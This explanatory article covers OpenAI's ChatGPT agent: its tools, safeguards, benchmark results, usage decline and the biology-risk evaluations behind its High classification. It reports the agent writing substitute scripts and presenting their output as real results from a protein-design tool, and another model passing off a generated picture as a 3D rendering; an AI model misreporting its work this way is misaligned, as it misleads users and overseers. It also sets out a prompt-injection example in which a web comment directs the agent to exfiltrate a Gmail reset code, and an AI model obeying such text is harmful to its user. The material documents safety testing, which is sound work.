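# ChatGPT agent (2025–2026): OpenAI's successor to Operator and its first High biological classification

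## What ChatGPT agent was and how it worked

ChatGPT agent was a mode of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in which the model worked on its own virtual computer. It browsed websites, filled in forms, ran code and produced files such as spreadsheets and slides. OpenAI launched it for paying subscribers on 17 July 2025 and withdrew it in the summer of 2026. It replaced Operator, an earlier OpenAI product, and absorbed the abilities of deep research, another earlier product. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology, a level in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities that requires strong safeguards before release.

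### Operator and deep research

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to Pro, ChatGPT's most expensive personal plan. *Introducing Operator* (2025) described Operator as an agent, a system that carries out tasks independently. *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), OpenAI's companion post on the underlying model, explained how it worked. The model received a screenshot of the browser, reasoned in text about the next step using that screenshot and earlier ones, and then clicked, scrolled or typed. It repeated this process with new screenshots until it judged the task finished or needed the user. Because it worked from screenshots, it could use sites that offered no API (an interface through which programs exchange data directly).

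OpenAI published a handful of Operator trials, with ten attempts at each prompt. Operator entered a grocery list into the to-do app Todoist all ten times, but found a suitable townhouse on the property site Redfin only three times. It found a London concert hall eight times when the prompt spelled out the hours and pointed to the site's filters, and three times without that guidance. It succeeded in formatting text in an unfamiliar web editor four times. Ten attempts at a few chosen prompts give only a rough success rate, but they suggest Operator was good at short, repetitive clicking and poor at precise editing. OpenAI also named slideshows and calendars as weak points, and VentureBeat (2025) noted that Operator could work only with websites, not with programs that run locally on a PC.

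Deep research followed on 2 February. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it ran on a version of o3, a reasoning model the company had not yet released. The user asked a question and, after 5 to 30 minutes, received a cited report that could draw on hundreds of online sources. Deep research could also run Python code, but at launch it could access only the open web and files the user uploaded. OpenAI acknowledged that deep research sometimes invented facts, had trouble telling authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

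OpenAI was already planning to combine Operator and deep research in February 2025, and *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explained why that July. Operator could not analyse in depth or write detailed reports, while deep research could not click through a site to refine its results or reach pages behind a login. OpenAI had also noticed that many requests to Operator were better suited to deep research, though it published no figure. Users probably misjudged this because they had to pick a tool before they knew what kind of work the task would need, a choice the merger left to the model.

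### The tools and the shared computer

The model was new, though not a new generation. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the document that reports its safety tests and safeguards, OpenAI placed it in the same family as o3. It had these tools:

- A visual browser, which it operated from screenshots, as Operator had.
- A text browser, for simpler queries and for reading large amounts of text.
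- A terminal (a command line), where it ran code, analysed data and generated slides and spreadsheets.
- Connectors to the user's apps, such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. Through these it could look things up. To act on those sites it needed the user to log in through the browser.

At launch, OpenAI limited the terminal's internet access to GET requests, which fetch data from a server. The terminal could use them only for images, certain datasets such as commonly used government ones, and associated information.

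All the tools shared one virtual computer, so the model could switch between them without losing its work. It could download a file in the text browser, change it with a command in the terminal and look at the result in the visual browser. The computer ran remotely, according to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT. The agent also cryptographically signed its web requests, so sites that checked for the signature could tell its traffic from a person's.

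### One task from start to finish

Two of OpenAI's launch examples, a briefing on upcoming client meetings and a slide deck, combine into a task that uses most of the system. Suppose that a consultant wanted slides on next week's clients, with recent news about each. The model planned its own route and could take a different one on another run, but a typical course would have been this:

1. The consultant selected agent mode from the tools menu, or typed "/agent", and described the job. An on-screen narration then showed what the model was doing, and the consultant could interrupt or redirect it at any point.
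2. The model read the calendar through a connector, which was quicker than clicking through a calendar page.
3. It searched for news in the text browser and switched to the visual browser for sites with menus, filters or charts.
4. One useful article sat behind a subscription. The model paused and asked the consultant to take over the browser. The consultant logged in and handed control back, and the model tried to carry on from where it had stopped. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, the company warned that this sometimes failed, in which case the run had to start again or the model asked a second time.
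5. The model built the slides with code in the terminal. The consultant could edit them, though OpenAI called this feature a beta and admitted that the formatting could look rudimentary.
6. The consultant asked the model to email the deck to a colleague. That meant another login, this time to a mail site, where the consultant had to stay and supervise. Before sending, the model asked for confirmation.

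The consultant could then set the task to repeat every week.

### How the controls worked

OpenAI trained the model to request confirmation before it finalised any action that affected the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. The user could then approve, correct or redirect it. Because this behaviour was trained, the protection depended on the model identifying such actions when it reached them.

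Watch mode came on when the visual browser entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. If the user went inactive or left the conversation, the system paused the agent. This check could establish that someone was present, but not that they were reading closely.

While the user controlled the browser in takeover mode, the system took no screenshots, and OpenAI said that it neither collected nor stored passwords or anything else the user entered. Cookies stayed in the remote browser after the takeover, however, so the agent could keep using the account until the session expired or the user cleared it with one click in the settings.

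OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory, the details that the chatbot keeps about a user between conversations, because of the risk of prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone places instructions in a web page or file, and the agent reads them and follows them against the user's wishes. OpenAI gave the example of a user who asks the agent to choose a restaurant after checking their calendar and recent emails. The agent then opens a web page where a malicious comment contains instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another site. Without access to memory, the agent could not leak anything from it, and the limits on the terminal removed another way to send out stolen data. Neither measure protected the inbox in the example, so OpenAI advised users to enable only the apps that a task needed.

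The model was meant to refuse some requests, including bank transfers, and OpenAI blocked certain websites altogether. Within those limits, the agent still had a good deal of freedom. The AI Agent Index placed its autonomy at levels 2 to 4. The range was wide because the user could take control at any time, but the agent would sometimes proceed if it asked for feedback and received none.

### Plans, limits and countries

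Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, got 400 agent messages a month. Plus ($20) and Team ($30) subscribers got 40 and could buy more with credits. Only requests that started a task counted toward the limit, not clarifications or logins along the way. Each run of a scheduled task used one message. Free accounts had no access.

OpenAI had promised Plus and Team users access within days, but the rollout was delayed. BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* (2025) attributed the delay to heavy demand from Pro users. On 24 July, OpenAI said the rollout to Pro, Plus and Team users was complete, as The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Finally Rolling Out ChatGPT Agent for Eligible Users After Week-Long Delay* (2025) reported. Enterprise and Edu customers got access on 8 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) release notes, though on Enterprise plans the mode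 was off until an administrator enabled it.

ChatGPT agent was not available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland at launch. OpenAI said it was still working on access there, and its help page later listed the mode as available in all supported countries. Operator's separate site closed a few weeks after launch. Deep research kept its own menu option because it gave longer, more detailed answers by default.

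### The vocabulary of the safety tests

In a prompt injection, an attacker turns an agent against its own user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request to get help the model should refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many harmful requests. It worries developers more because an attacker who has one doesn't need a new method for each request. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with the developer's agreement, to find such weaknesses before others do.

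Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than without it. A model that knows a great deal about viruses may still give little uplift if a search engine would have helped the person as much. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers often use a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. Otherwise, a low score might only mean that the model declined to answer.

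### The Preparedness Framework in April 2025

The High label comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version is dated 15 April, three months before the agent's launch. The policy covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It tests biology first and uses the results as the indicator for chemistry too, because biological threats could be more severe. The policy applies to new frontier models and to any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability.

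Each tracked category has two thresholds. High means a model significantly increases an existing risk. Critical means a model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical threshold | The model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, completes the making of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
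| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model to the High standard, and have safeguards against misuse in place before outside release | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

In the High threshold, a "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, not a complete layperson. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Help that earlier chatbots already gave therefore counts towards the threshold, so a model could in principle reach High without being much better than the one before it.

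Before releasing a High model, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can argue that users cannot get dangerous help because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch misuse before the damage is done, or that only trustworthy people have access. It can combine these arguments, as long as they cover every plausible route to the harm. Separate security controls are meant to keep outsiders and insiders from stealing or tampering with the model. OpenAI also commits to publishing its test results and information about its safeguards, with redactions where needed. It commits to outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available.

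Under the policy, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must say so publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer.

A critic on the forum LessWrong objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the biology threshold leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, and that nobody can tell what level of assurance would suffice for the safeguards. The objection is fair. OpenAI sets score levels in advance for its automated tests, but treats them as indications to weigh with the rest of the evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision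 and can do so without the group. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

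## Benchmark scores, tests on paid work and actual use

OpenAI cited ChatGPT agent's increased capabilities when it decided to treat the model as High capability in biology. The scores it published at launch in July 2025 roughly indicate how much those capabilities had increased in other fields, though they are now mainly of historical interest.

### OpenAI's launch scores

| Test | What the model had to do | ChatGPT agent | For comparison |
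|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions in a broad range of subjects | 41.6% | 44.4% with several attempts per question |
| FrontierMath | Solve unpublished mathematics problems that often take experts hours or days | 27.4% | Well above o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure information on the web | 68.9% | Deep research: 51.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | Edit spreadsheets based on real-world cases | 45.5% | Humans: 71.3% |
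| Internal knowledge-work test | Produce professional documents and analyses | As good as experts or better in about half the cases | Well above o3 and o4-mini |

The 41.6% on Humanity's Last Exam counts one attempt per question. OpenAI got the 44.4% by running up to eight attempts at once and keeping the one in which the model reported the most confidence. The gain was small, either because the model's confidence was a weak guide to correctness or because the extra attempts seldom produced a correct answer. Scores have since risen, and *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for rival developer Anthropic's current model, lists 74.2% on this test with tools.

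On the 912 tasks in SpreadsheetBench, ChatGPT agent scored 45.5% when it could edit the spreadsheet file directly and 35.3% when it could not, compared with 23.3% for o3. It did better on changes to particular cells (50.6%) than on changes to whole sheets (37.5%). OpenAI also compared it with Microsoft's Copilot in Excel, which had scored 20.0%. That score came from Excel on Windows, while OpenAI graded its own models in LibreOffice on a Mac. An older model, GPT-4o, scored 18.4% in the Excel setup and 16.8% in the LibreOffice one, so the difference in software can't explain the 25-point gap between ChatGPT agent and Copilot.

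For the knowledge-work test, experts compared the agent's output with work by top performers in each field. Tasks included analysing competing urgent-care providers and finding suitable water wells for a hydrogen plant. The agent succeeded about half the time across tasks of different lengths. This is the most striking launch result and the hardest to check, because the test was internal to OpenAI. The agent also beat deep research and o3 on a second internal test, which used financial models that a junior investment banker might build. OpenAI also reported that the agent outperformed humans on DSBench, a public test of data analysis and modelling, and scored higher than Operator's model on WebArena, which tests tasks on websites.

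### How browsing can inflate a score

A model with web access may find the answer to a test question instead of working it out, because people post sample questions from well-known tests on blogs and discuss the solutions. OpenAI blocked sites on which it had already seen the model cheat. It also had a second model read everything that the agent's tools returned and look for pages whose main purpose was to give the exact answer to the question. When it found one, OpenAI marked the whole attempt as wrong, even if the agent might have answered correctly without it. The second model allowed sources that a diligent person might consult, such as papers and documentation, even when they contained the answer.

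The marking rule errs against the agent, as it should when a developer tests its own product. A blocklist is a weaker defence because archives and other sites may host copies of a blocked page. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes this point about a different test. OpenAI gave no error rate for the monitor in its launch post, so it is hard to tell how much score inflation remained.

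On FrontierMath, browsing also made the comparison between models uneven. ChatGPT agent had a browser, a terminal and up to 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for each answer. The older models could run Python but had no browser, and their limit was 100,000 tokens. OpenAI, which had exclusive access to 237 of the 290 questions, ran the agent itself, and the research group Epoch AI graded the answers. The agent's lead over o3 therefore reflects its better tools as well as any improvement in the model. The distinction matters for judging how much the model itself had improved, though it may not matter to someone choosing a product.

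Epoch AI later found evidence that the tools made a real difference. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), it pooled its stored results and found that 165 of 290 problems had been solved by some model on some attempt. ChatGPT agent was the only model to solve 14 of these, while 32 runs of GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, added just one problem that no other run had solved. Epoch AI credited web search, which only ChatGPT agent had. None of the problems is a pure look-up, but some require adapting fairly obscure knowledge.

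That explanation is plausible, though Epoch AI had not yet tested it by giving other models a search tool. OpenAI's access to most of the questions seems a less likely cause, because GPT-5, also an OpenAI model, showed no similar advantage.

The same data show how inconsistent the agent was. It solved about 80 problems in a single run, but 142 (49%) at least once in 16 runs. So on many problems the agent could solve, a user who asked only once could easily have got a wrong answer.

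### The Remote Labor Index

These tests all use fairly contained tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 240 whole projects, mostly past jobs by freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

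Each agent received the client's brief and input files and had to produce finished work. Human evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. They did not use detailed checklists because early trials had shown that a design could meet every item on a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

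ChatGPT agent succeeded on 1.3% of the projects, or about three, while the best system at the time succeeded on 2.5%, or about six. A difference of three projects is weak evidence that the other system was better, but both success rates were clearly close to zero.

Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, suspected that the first round understated what the models could do. The index's in-house setups gave models one hour per project and included little of the relevant software. ChatGPT agent had its own computer, so it is less clear how far this criticism applies to its score.

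Later rounds had far more generous conditions. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the index's two developers, reports that models could work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional applications, while a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% under these conditions in the summer of 2026. Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and reported a score of 41.3%, compared with 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better setups probably account for some of the rise since 2025, but they are unlikely to account for most of it.

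### Why half the cases and 1.3% can both be right

Judges in OpenAI's internal test and in the Remote Labor Index used nearly the same standard, whether the agent's work was at least as good as a professional's. The agent met it about half the time in OpenAI's test and 1.3% of the time in the index, so the gap probably comes mostly from the tasks. OpenAI's examples called for research, text and tables, which suit an agent with a browser and a terminal, while the index leans heavily towards images, video, sound and 3D models.

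Results for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, showed a similar pattern. Brand and Burnham reported that it matched or beat professionals on 71% of tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI test made up mostly of research and writing. The Center for AI Safety reported that the same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

Another possible explanation is that errors add up over a long project. If an agent gets each of a job's 20 parts right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the whole job without a mistake only about 12% of the time. This must matter to some extent, but the index provides little evidence that it is the main cause. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer. Models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished some long ones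 in minutes.

Scores also depend on how the work is graded. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a client has to open the delivered files to judge a project. In one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a proper rendering of its crude 3D model. A grader who looked only at the picture would have missed this. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%.

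*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds reasons that apply to benchmarks in general. Test designers often set the difficulty relative to earlier models rather than people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train a model for the test. The gap has narrowed since ChatGPT agent's time but has not closed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from the organisation.

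### How many people used it

The best available usage figures are second-hand. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, the technology news outlet The Information reported that ChatGPT agent peaked at launch with four million weekly paying users, about 11% of the 35 million people who then paid for ChatGPT. The number fell below one million within months.

Some of that fall is normal after a heavily publicised launch, when many people try a product once. But a loss of three-quarters is large, and the users had already paid for access. The Information attributed the fall partly to people not knowing what the agent was for, or that it existed. Slowness, unreliability and security problems also put users off.

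The Decoder also blamed the name. ChatGPT could already browse and run code in other modes, and OpenAI had earlier called deep research an agent. The Decoder considered the virtual browser the only real novelty, and the name did not suggest it.

The message limits may have contributed. Plus users got fewer than ten tasks a week, which is not much for someone still learning which tasks work. This is a guess, and neither outlet reported it as a reason. The complaint about reliability has firmer support, because the agent's FrontierMath results varied a lot between runs.

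About six months after the launch, The Decoder described OpenAI as turning to specialised agents such as Shopping Research, which recommended products. A narrow tool is easier to explain, and easier to make reliable because it has fewer features.

### ChatGPT Work and the end of agent mode

OpenAI soon returned to a general agent with ChatGPT Work, launched on 9 July 2026 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). It could work on a project for hours, gather material from a user's apps and produce documents, spreadsheets, slides or small web apps. It ran on a newer model, GPT-5.6, and used technology from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The desktop version could also operate programs on the user's own computer. OpenAI based usage on how much work a task required instead of a fixed number of messages. Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers got it first on web and mobile,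 and Plus and Business customers got it over the following days.

Around the same time, agent mode began disappearing from users' menus. Bradleycooper, a Plus subscriber, asked about it on OpenAI's community forum in a thread called *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*. A support representative treated the problem as a fault under investigation and suggested typing "@agent" instead. Bradleycooper found that narrowing the browser window brought the option back. Neither workaround helped other subscribers, and some complained that support kept asking them to reinstall the app or repeat other basic checks. One noticed that a search result for ChatGPT agent now led to the Work page and guessed that OpenAI was moving everyone to Work.

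OpenAI eventually confirmed that guess with a notice on its help page saying that ChatGPT agent was "no longer available" and directing users to Work. The text below the notice still described agent mode as available on paid plans. OpenAI did not give a withdrawal date there or in its release notes from 14 August to the end of October. Users may have lost access on different dates. One subscriber in the forum thread had been without the mode for more than a month, while another could still start it the day before posting.

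The main objection from former users was that Work could not do everything agent mode had done. One wrote that Work could open LinkedIn but had to stop when the site asked for a login, because it had no way to hand the browser to the user and take it back. Another had used agent mode to try out a web application with a test account, but Work refused to do this even after the user had logged in by hand. These are a few complaints from a support forum, so they don't show how many people relied on such tasks.

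OpenAI addressed the problem on 25 August, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Work's browser could now show a site's login screen, let the user enter a password hidden from the model, and then continue the task. As in agent mode, it asked for confirmation before steps such as a payment. The feature covered only some websites, and only Plus and Pro subscribers received it.

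## The biology tests and the decision to treat the agent as High capability

At launch, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote that it had chosen to be cautious, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The decision triggered the same safeguards that confirmed High capability would have. OpenAI rated the agent below High in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, where the results were close to o3's.

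In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), posted on 18 June, OpenAI had placed o3 below High but said it expected upcoming models to reach that level. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said more specifically that he expected some of o3's successors to reach it. He was worried about novices replicating threats that experts already understand, not about entirely new ones. OpenAI also admitted in its June post that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

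Its rival Anthropic had taken a similar step in May 2025, applying stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out a comparable risk, as Ho and Berg (2025) recount in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

### The argument from small gains

OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and that the agent was a little better. Recent gains that might each look minor could together put a model over the threshold.

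This guards against the mistake of comparing each new model only with the last one and relaxing whenever the difference is small. A company that did so could release ten models without raising an alarm, even if the tenth were far more dangerous than the first. The framework's fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, guards against the same mistake.

The argument also supports acting before there is proof. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the burden of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent it, they would be worth having whenever the probability of the harm was above 1%. These numbers are invented, but the real ratio could easily be higher because the policy concerns thousands of deaths.

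The argument can't explain why High treatment began with the agent, because it would have supported the same treatment for o3 and will support it for every later model. To explain the choice, OpenAI would have needed to name a test result, or a probability that a model would seriously help novices, at which High treatment begins. OpenAI named neither when it announced the decision.

In April 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 did not reach High, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. Zach Stein-Perlman, who analyses AI companies' safety claims, objected in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI had called its models "on the cusp" without explaining how it knew, or what results would change its mind. Outsiders therefore could not verify that o3 was below the High threshold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult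 questions about laboratory problems, o3 later scored 42.0%, well above the 22.6% that human experts scored on questions chosen to suit their specialties.

Answering questions is very different from making a pathogen, so such scores do not show that o3 had reached the High threshold either. But the objection is sound, and it counts more against OpenAI's earlier decision to leave o3 below High than against its decision about the agent.

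### The written tests

For most of its own tests, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of the agent with web access. Its main written results were these:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 with browsing | – |
| Virology troubleshooting: 350 unpublished questions, some with images | No better than earlier models | Average: 40% |
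| Protocol troubleshooting: 108 short-answer questions | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert | Median expert: 42%; expert consensus: 54% |
| Tacit knowledge: multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | Between the two human scores | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; expert consensus: 80% |

The agent's clearest lead was in protocol troubleshooting. Each question described a laboratory procedure with a serious error and the failed result, and the task was to propose a fix. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience supplied the human scores.

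Even this result needs some care, because scores on the test depend on how the data is cleaned. OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for o3 with browsing, just above the median scientist. The score fell below the median when the company did more to remove answers that the model could have found online. Ho and Berg had a more basic doubt about the underlying question set. Its designers planted artificial errors in published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

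Every model that OpenAI tested scored above the human average on the virology test, including the much older GPT-4o, which the company never treated as High. Beating the human average was clearly not enough to trigger the classification. Ho and Berg argued that a poor score on this kind of test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a strong score is ambiguous because no benchmark captures the difficulty of real laboratory work.

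OpenAI also had experts from Signature Science, a national security and life sciences company, test whether the model could help design new biological threats. This ability is relevant to the Critical threshold, the one above High. The experts rated none of their sessions as Critical. They found that the model summarised published work effectively but gave no significant help with new designs beyond what existing resources offered.

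OpenAI described all of its results as lower bounds, since better prompting, more training or longer runs might bring out more ability. That is a reason for caution, but it also applied to o3.

### SecureBio's assessment

The most informative comparison with o3 came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had also written the virology questions. Eight of its staff used the helpful-only agent through the ChatGPT interface. They judged it about as capable as o3 on most kinds of task, but better at tasks that required finding and combining many sources.

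From its tests, SecureBio chose hard questions that o3 had answered correctly in no more than three of ten runs, and control questions that o3 had always answered correctly. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent got the ten control questions right and failed the 15 hard ones, much as o3 did.

The gain appeared on World-Class Biology, a test of rare expertise. SecureBio selected ten questions that o3 usually missed and that depended on a thorough literature search, with answers that might appear in only one publication. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. A model with a 15% chance on each question would get four or more right about 5% of the time, so luck is unlikely but can't be ruled out. The result is decent evidence that the agent was better at this kind of question, but it doesn't show how much better the agent was at biology in general.

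SecureBio also gave the agent ten questions from each of its tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, but the agent's behaviour apparently changed during the testing. It stopped searching and running code at length and began answering after a single reasoning step, usually of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's, probably because of a fault in the product at the time, so these results provide little evidence either way.

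On longer tasks the results were mixed:

- The agent wrote code to design DNA fragments and got a perfect score in nearly every run. The helpful-only version of o3 later got a perfect score too, so this task left little room to show improvement.
- It partly succeeded at a simulated task about acquiring a pathogen, and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models.
- It failed to install or run a protein-design tool. It then wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as real results from the tool. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

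The fabricated results are worrying in a product people used for research, but they also limit how much it could help a novice. A novice could spend weeks on a made-up result that an expert might recognize as wrong.

Two virologists from SecureBio also spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent. They found its citations more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure papers easier to reach. It could handle several related requests at once, including background, experimental design and practical advice. A test made of separate questions would miss most of that benefit. The benefit is what one would expect from giving a model like o3 the research abilities of deep research.

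### What seven experts thought

OpenAI asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They judged it close to a subject-matter expert in knowledge and troubleshooting. It did worse at operating tools, partly because of incomplete answers and technical glitches.

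The experts thought the agent would mainly benefit graduate students and researchers moving between fields, who already had laboratory experience and could judge its answers. For them, it might reduce days of research to minutes. Less experienced users, such as undergraduates with some biology, would still need practical skills and judgement. The agent also made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. The experts were most concerned about a resourceful novice who persisted despite these problems.

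An undergraduate with some biology fits the framework's idea of a novice better than a graduate student with laboratory experience, so the experts saw the largest benefit for people somewhat above novice level. Their ratings are also impressions from a few hours' use, with no comparison group. They give some support to a precautionary decision, but would be weak evidence that the model had crossed the High threshold.

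### The novice experiment

OpenAI did run one experiment comparing how novices performed with and without the agent. Experienced red-teamers without a biosafety background first tried out the method, followed by contractors trained in science or engineering, but not biology. Everyone had at least a day to get used to the agent before taking two 60-minute quizzes covering anthrax and the plant toxin abrin. They took the first quiz with search engines but no chatbot, and the second with the agent. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions, and graders could give partial credit.

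| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference | Rough 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points | −3 to +15 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points | −13 to +11 points |

OpenAI published the averages and their 95% intervals. Combining the two margins of error for each quiz gives a margin of error for the difference of √(4.3² + 7.9²) ≈ 9.0 points for abrin and √(7.4² + 9.7²) ≈ 12.2 points for anthrax. This calculation assumes that different people took each quiz with and without the agent. The group sizes suggest that they did, and that those who took one quiz unaided took the other with the agent.

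Both intervals include zero and a gain of ten points. Averaging the two differences gives a gain of about 2.5 points, with a rough interval from −5 to +10. The average helps cancel out differences between the groups and between the quizzes, but it can't correct for the order. The quiz with the agent always came second, so practice might have raised those scores or tiredness might have lowered them.

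OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The published intervals imply standard deviations of about 23 points for the abrin quiz and 27 for the anthrax quiz, so a d of 0.6 meant gains of about 14 and 16 points. The observed d was roughly 0.25 for abrin and −0.03 for anthrax.

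OpenAI then tested whether the effect exceeded 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. P-values this close to 1 are evidence against a large effect, strong for anthrax and borderline for abrin, but they do not exclude a moderate one. Nobody knows how many quiz points would make a practical difference to a would-be attacker, so a possible gain of five or ten points is hard to dismiss.

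A bigger problem with using the experiment to judge the model is that participants used a pre-release version of the product with safeguards in place. If the agent did not help them, either it had little useful to offer or it refused to help. The experts' experience with the helpful-only version makes refusals a plausible part of the explanation, but the quizzes cannot distinguish between the two.

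This is reasonable for testing the safeguards, which was OpenAI's purpose. But the High threshold concerns how much the model could help a novice without safeguards, and OpenAI reported no experiment that gave novices the helpful-only version. An hour is also short compared with the weeks or months that, by OpenAI's own account, an attacker would need to keep probing the model.

### How people responded

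Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, publicly defended the decision. He said he could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*, Fortune). He argued that materials are less of a barrier for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He thought the agent, without safeguards, could narrow the knowledge gap.

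Barak also rejected the idea that models offer only what a search engine could find, saying that this might have been true in 2024 but no longer was. The published tests only partly support him. The agent's most distinctive advantage over o3 was in finding and combining published sources, so a patient searcher could have found much of the information. But many people lack the patience or don't know where to look, and a tool that helps with both can provide real uplift.

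Outside biosecurity specialists responded positively. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described the decision to classify the agent as High without definitive evidence as a model for other developers. Teran left open whether the protections would work in practice.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *GPT Agent Is Standing By* that safeguards should be in place once they might be needed, without waiting for proof that they are. He also discussed the suspicion that companies talk up the danger of their models to sell them. He could see people saying this about Anthropic but found it implausible for OpenAI. The test results are stronger evidence against the suspicion, since a company trying to exaggerate its model's power would be unlikely to report that the model did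 no better than its predecessors on virology and passed off substitute scripts as a real tool. One reader of Mowshowitz's post worried instead that the safeguards might be "safety-washing", more impressive on paper than in use.

The decision was also voluntary, which bothered some observers. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted the publication Transformer as saying that humanity was relying on the "good graces of AI companies".

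### GPT-5, three weeks later

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, but for a different reason. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the model was still "on the cusp" of the threshold. OpenAI applied the label mainly to be ready for later, more capable updates.

The argument from small gains would have been hard to repeat for GPT-5, which showed little gain. SecureBio found it about level with o3, slightly weaker on some tests and slightly stronger on others. ChatGPT agent was still OpenAI's best model at protocol troubleshooting, and o3 still led on tacit knowledge.

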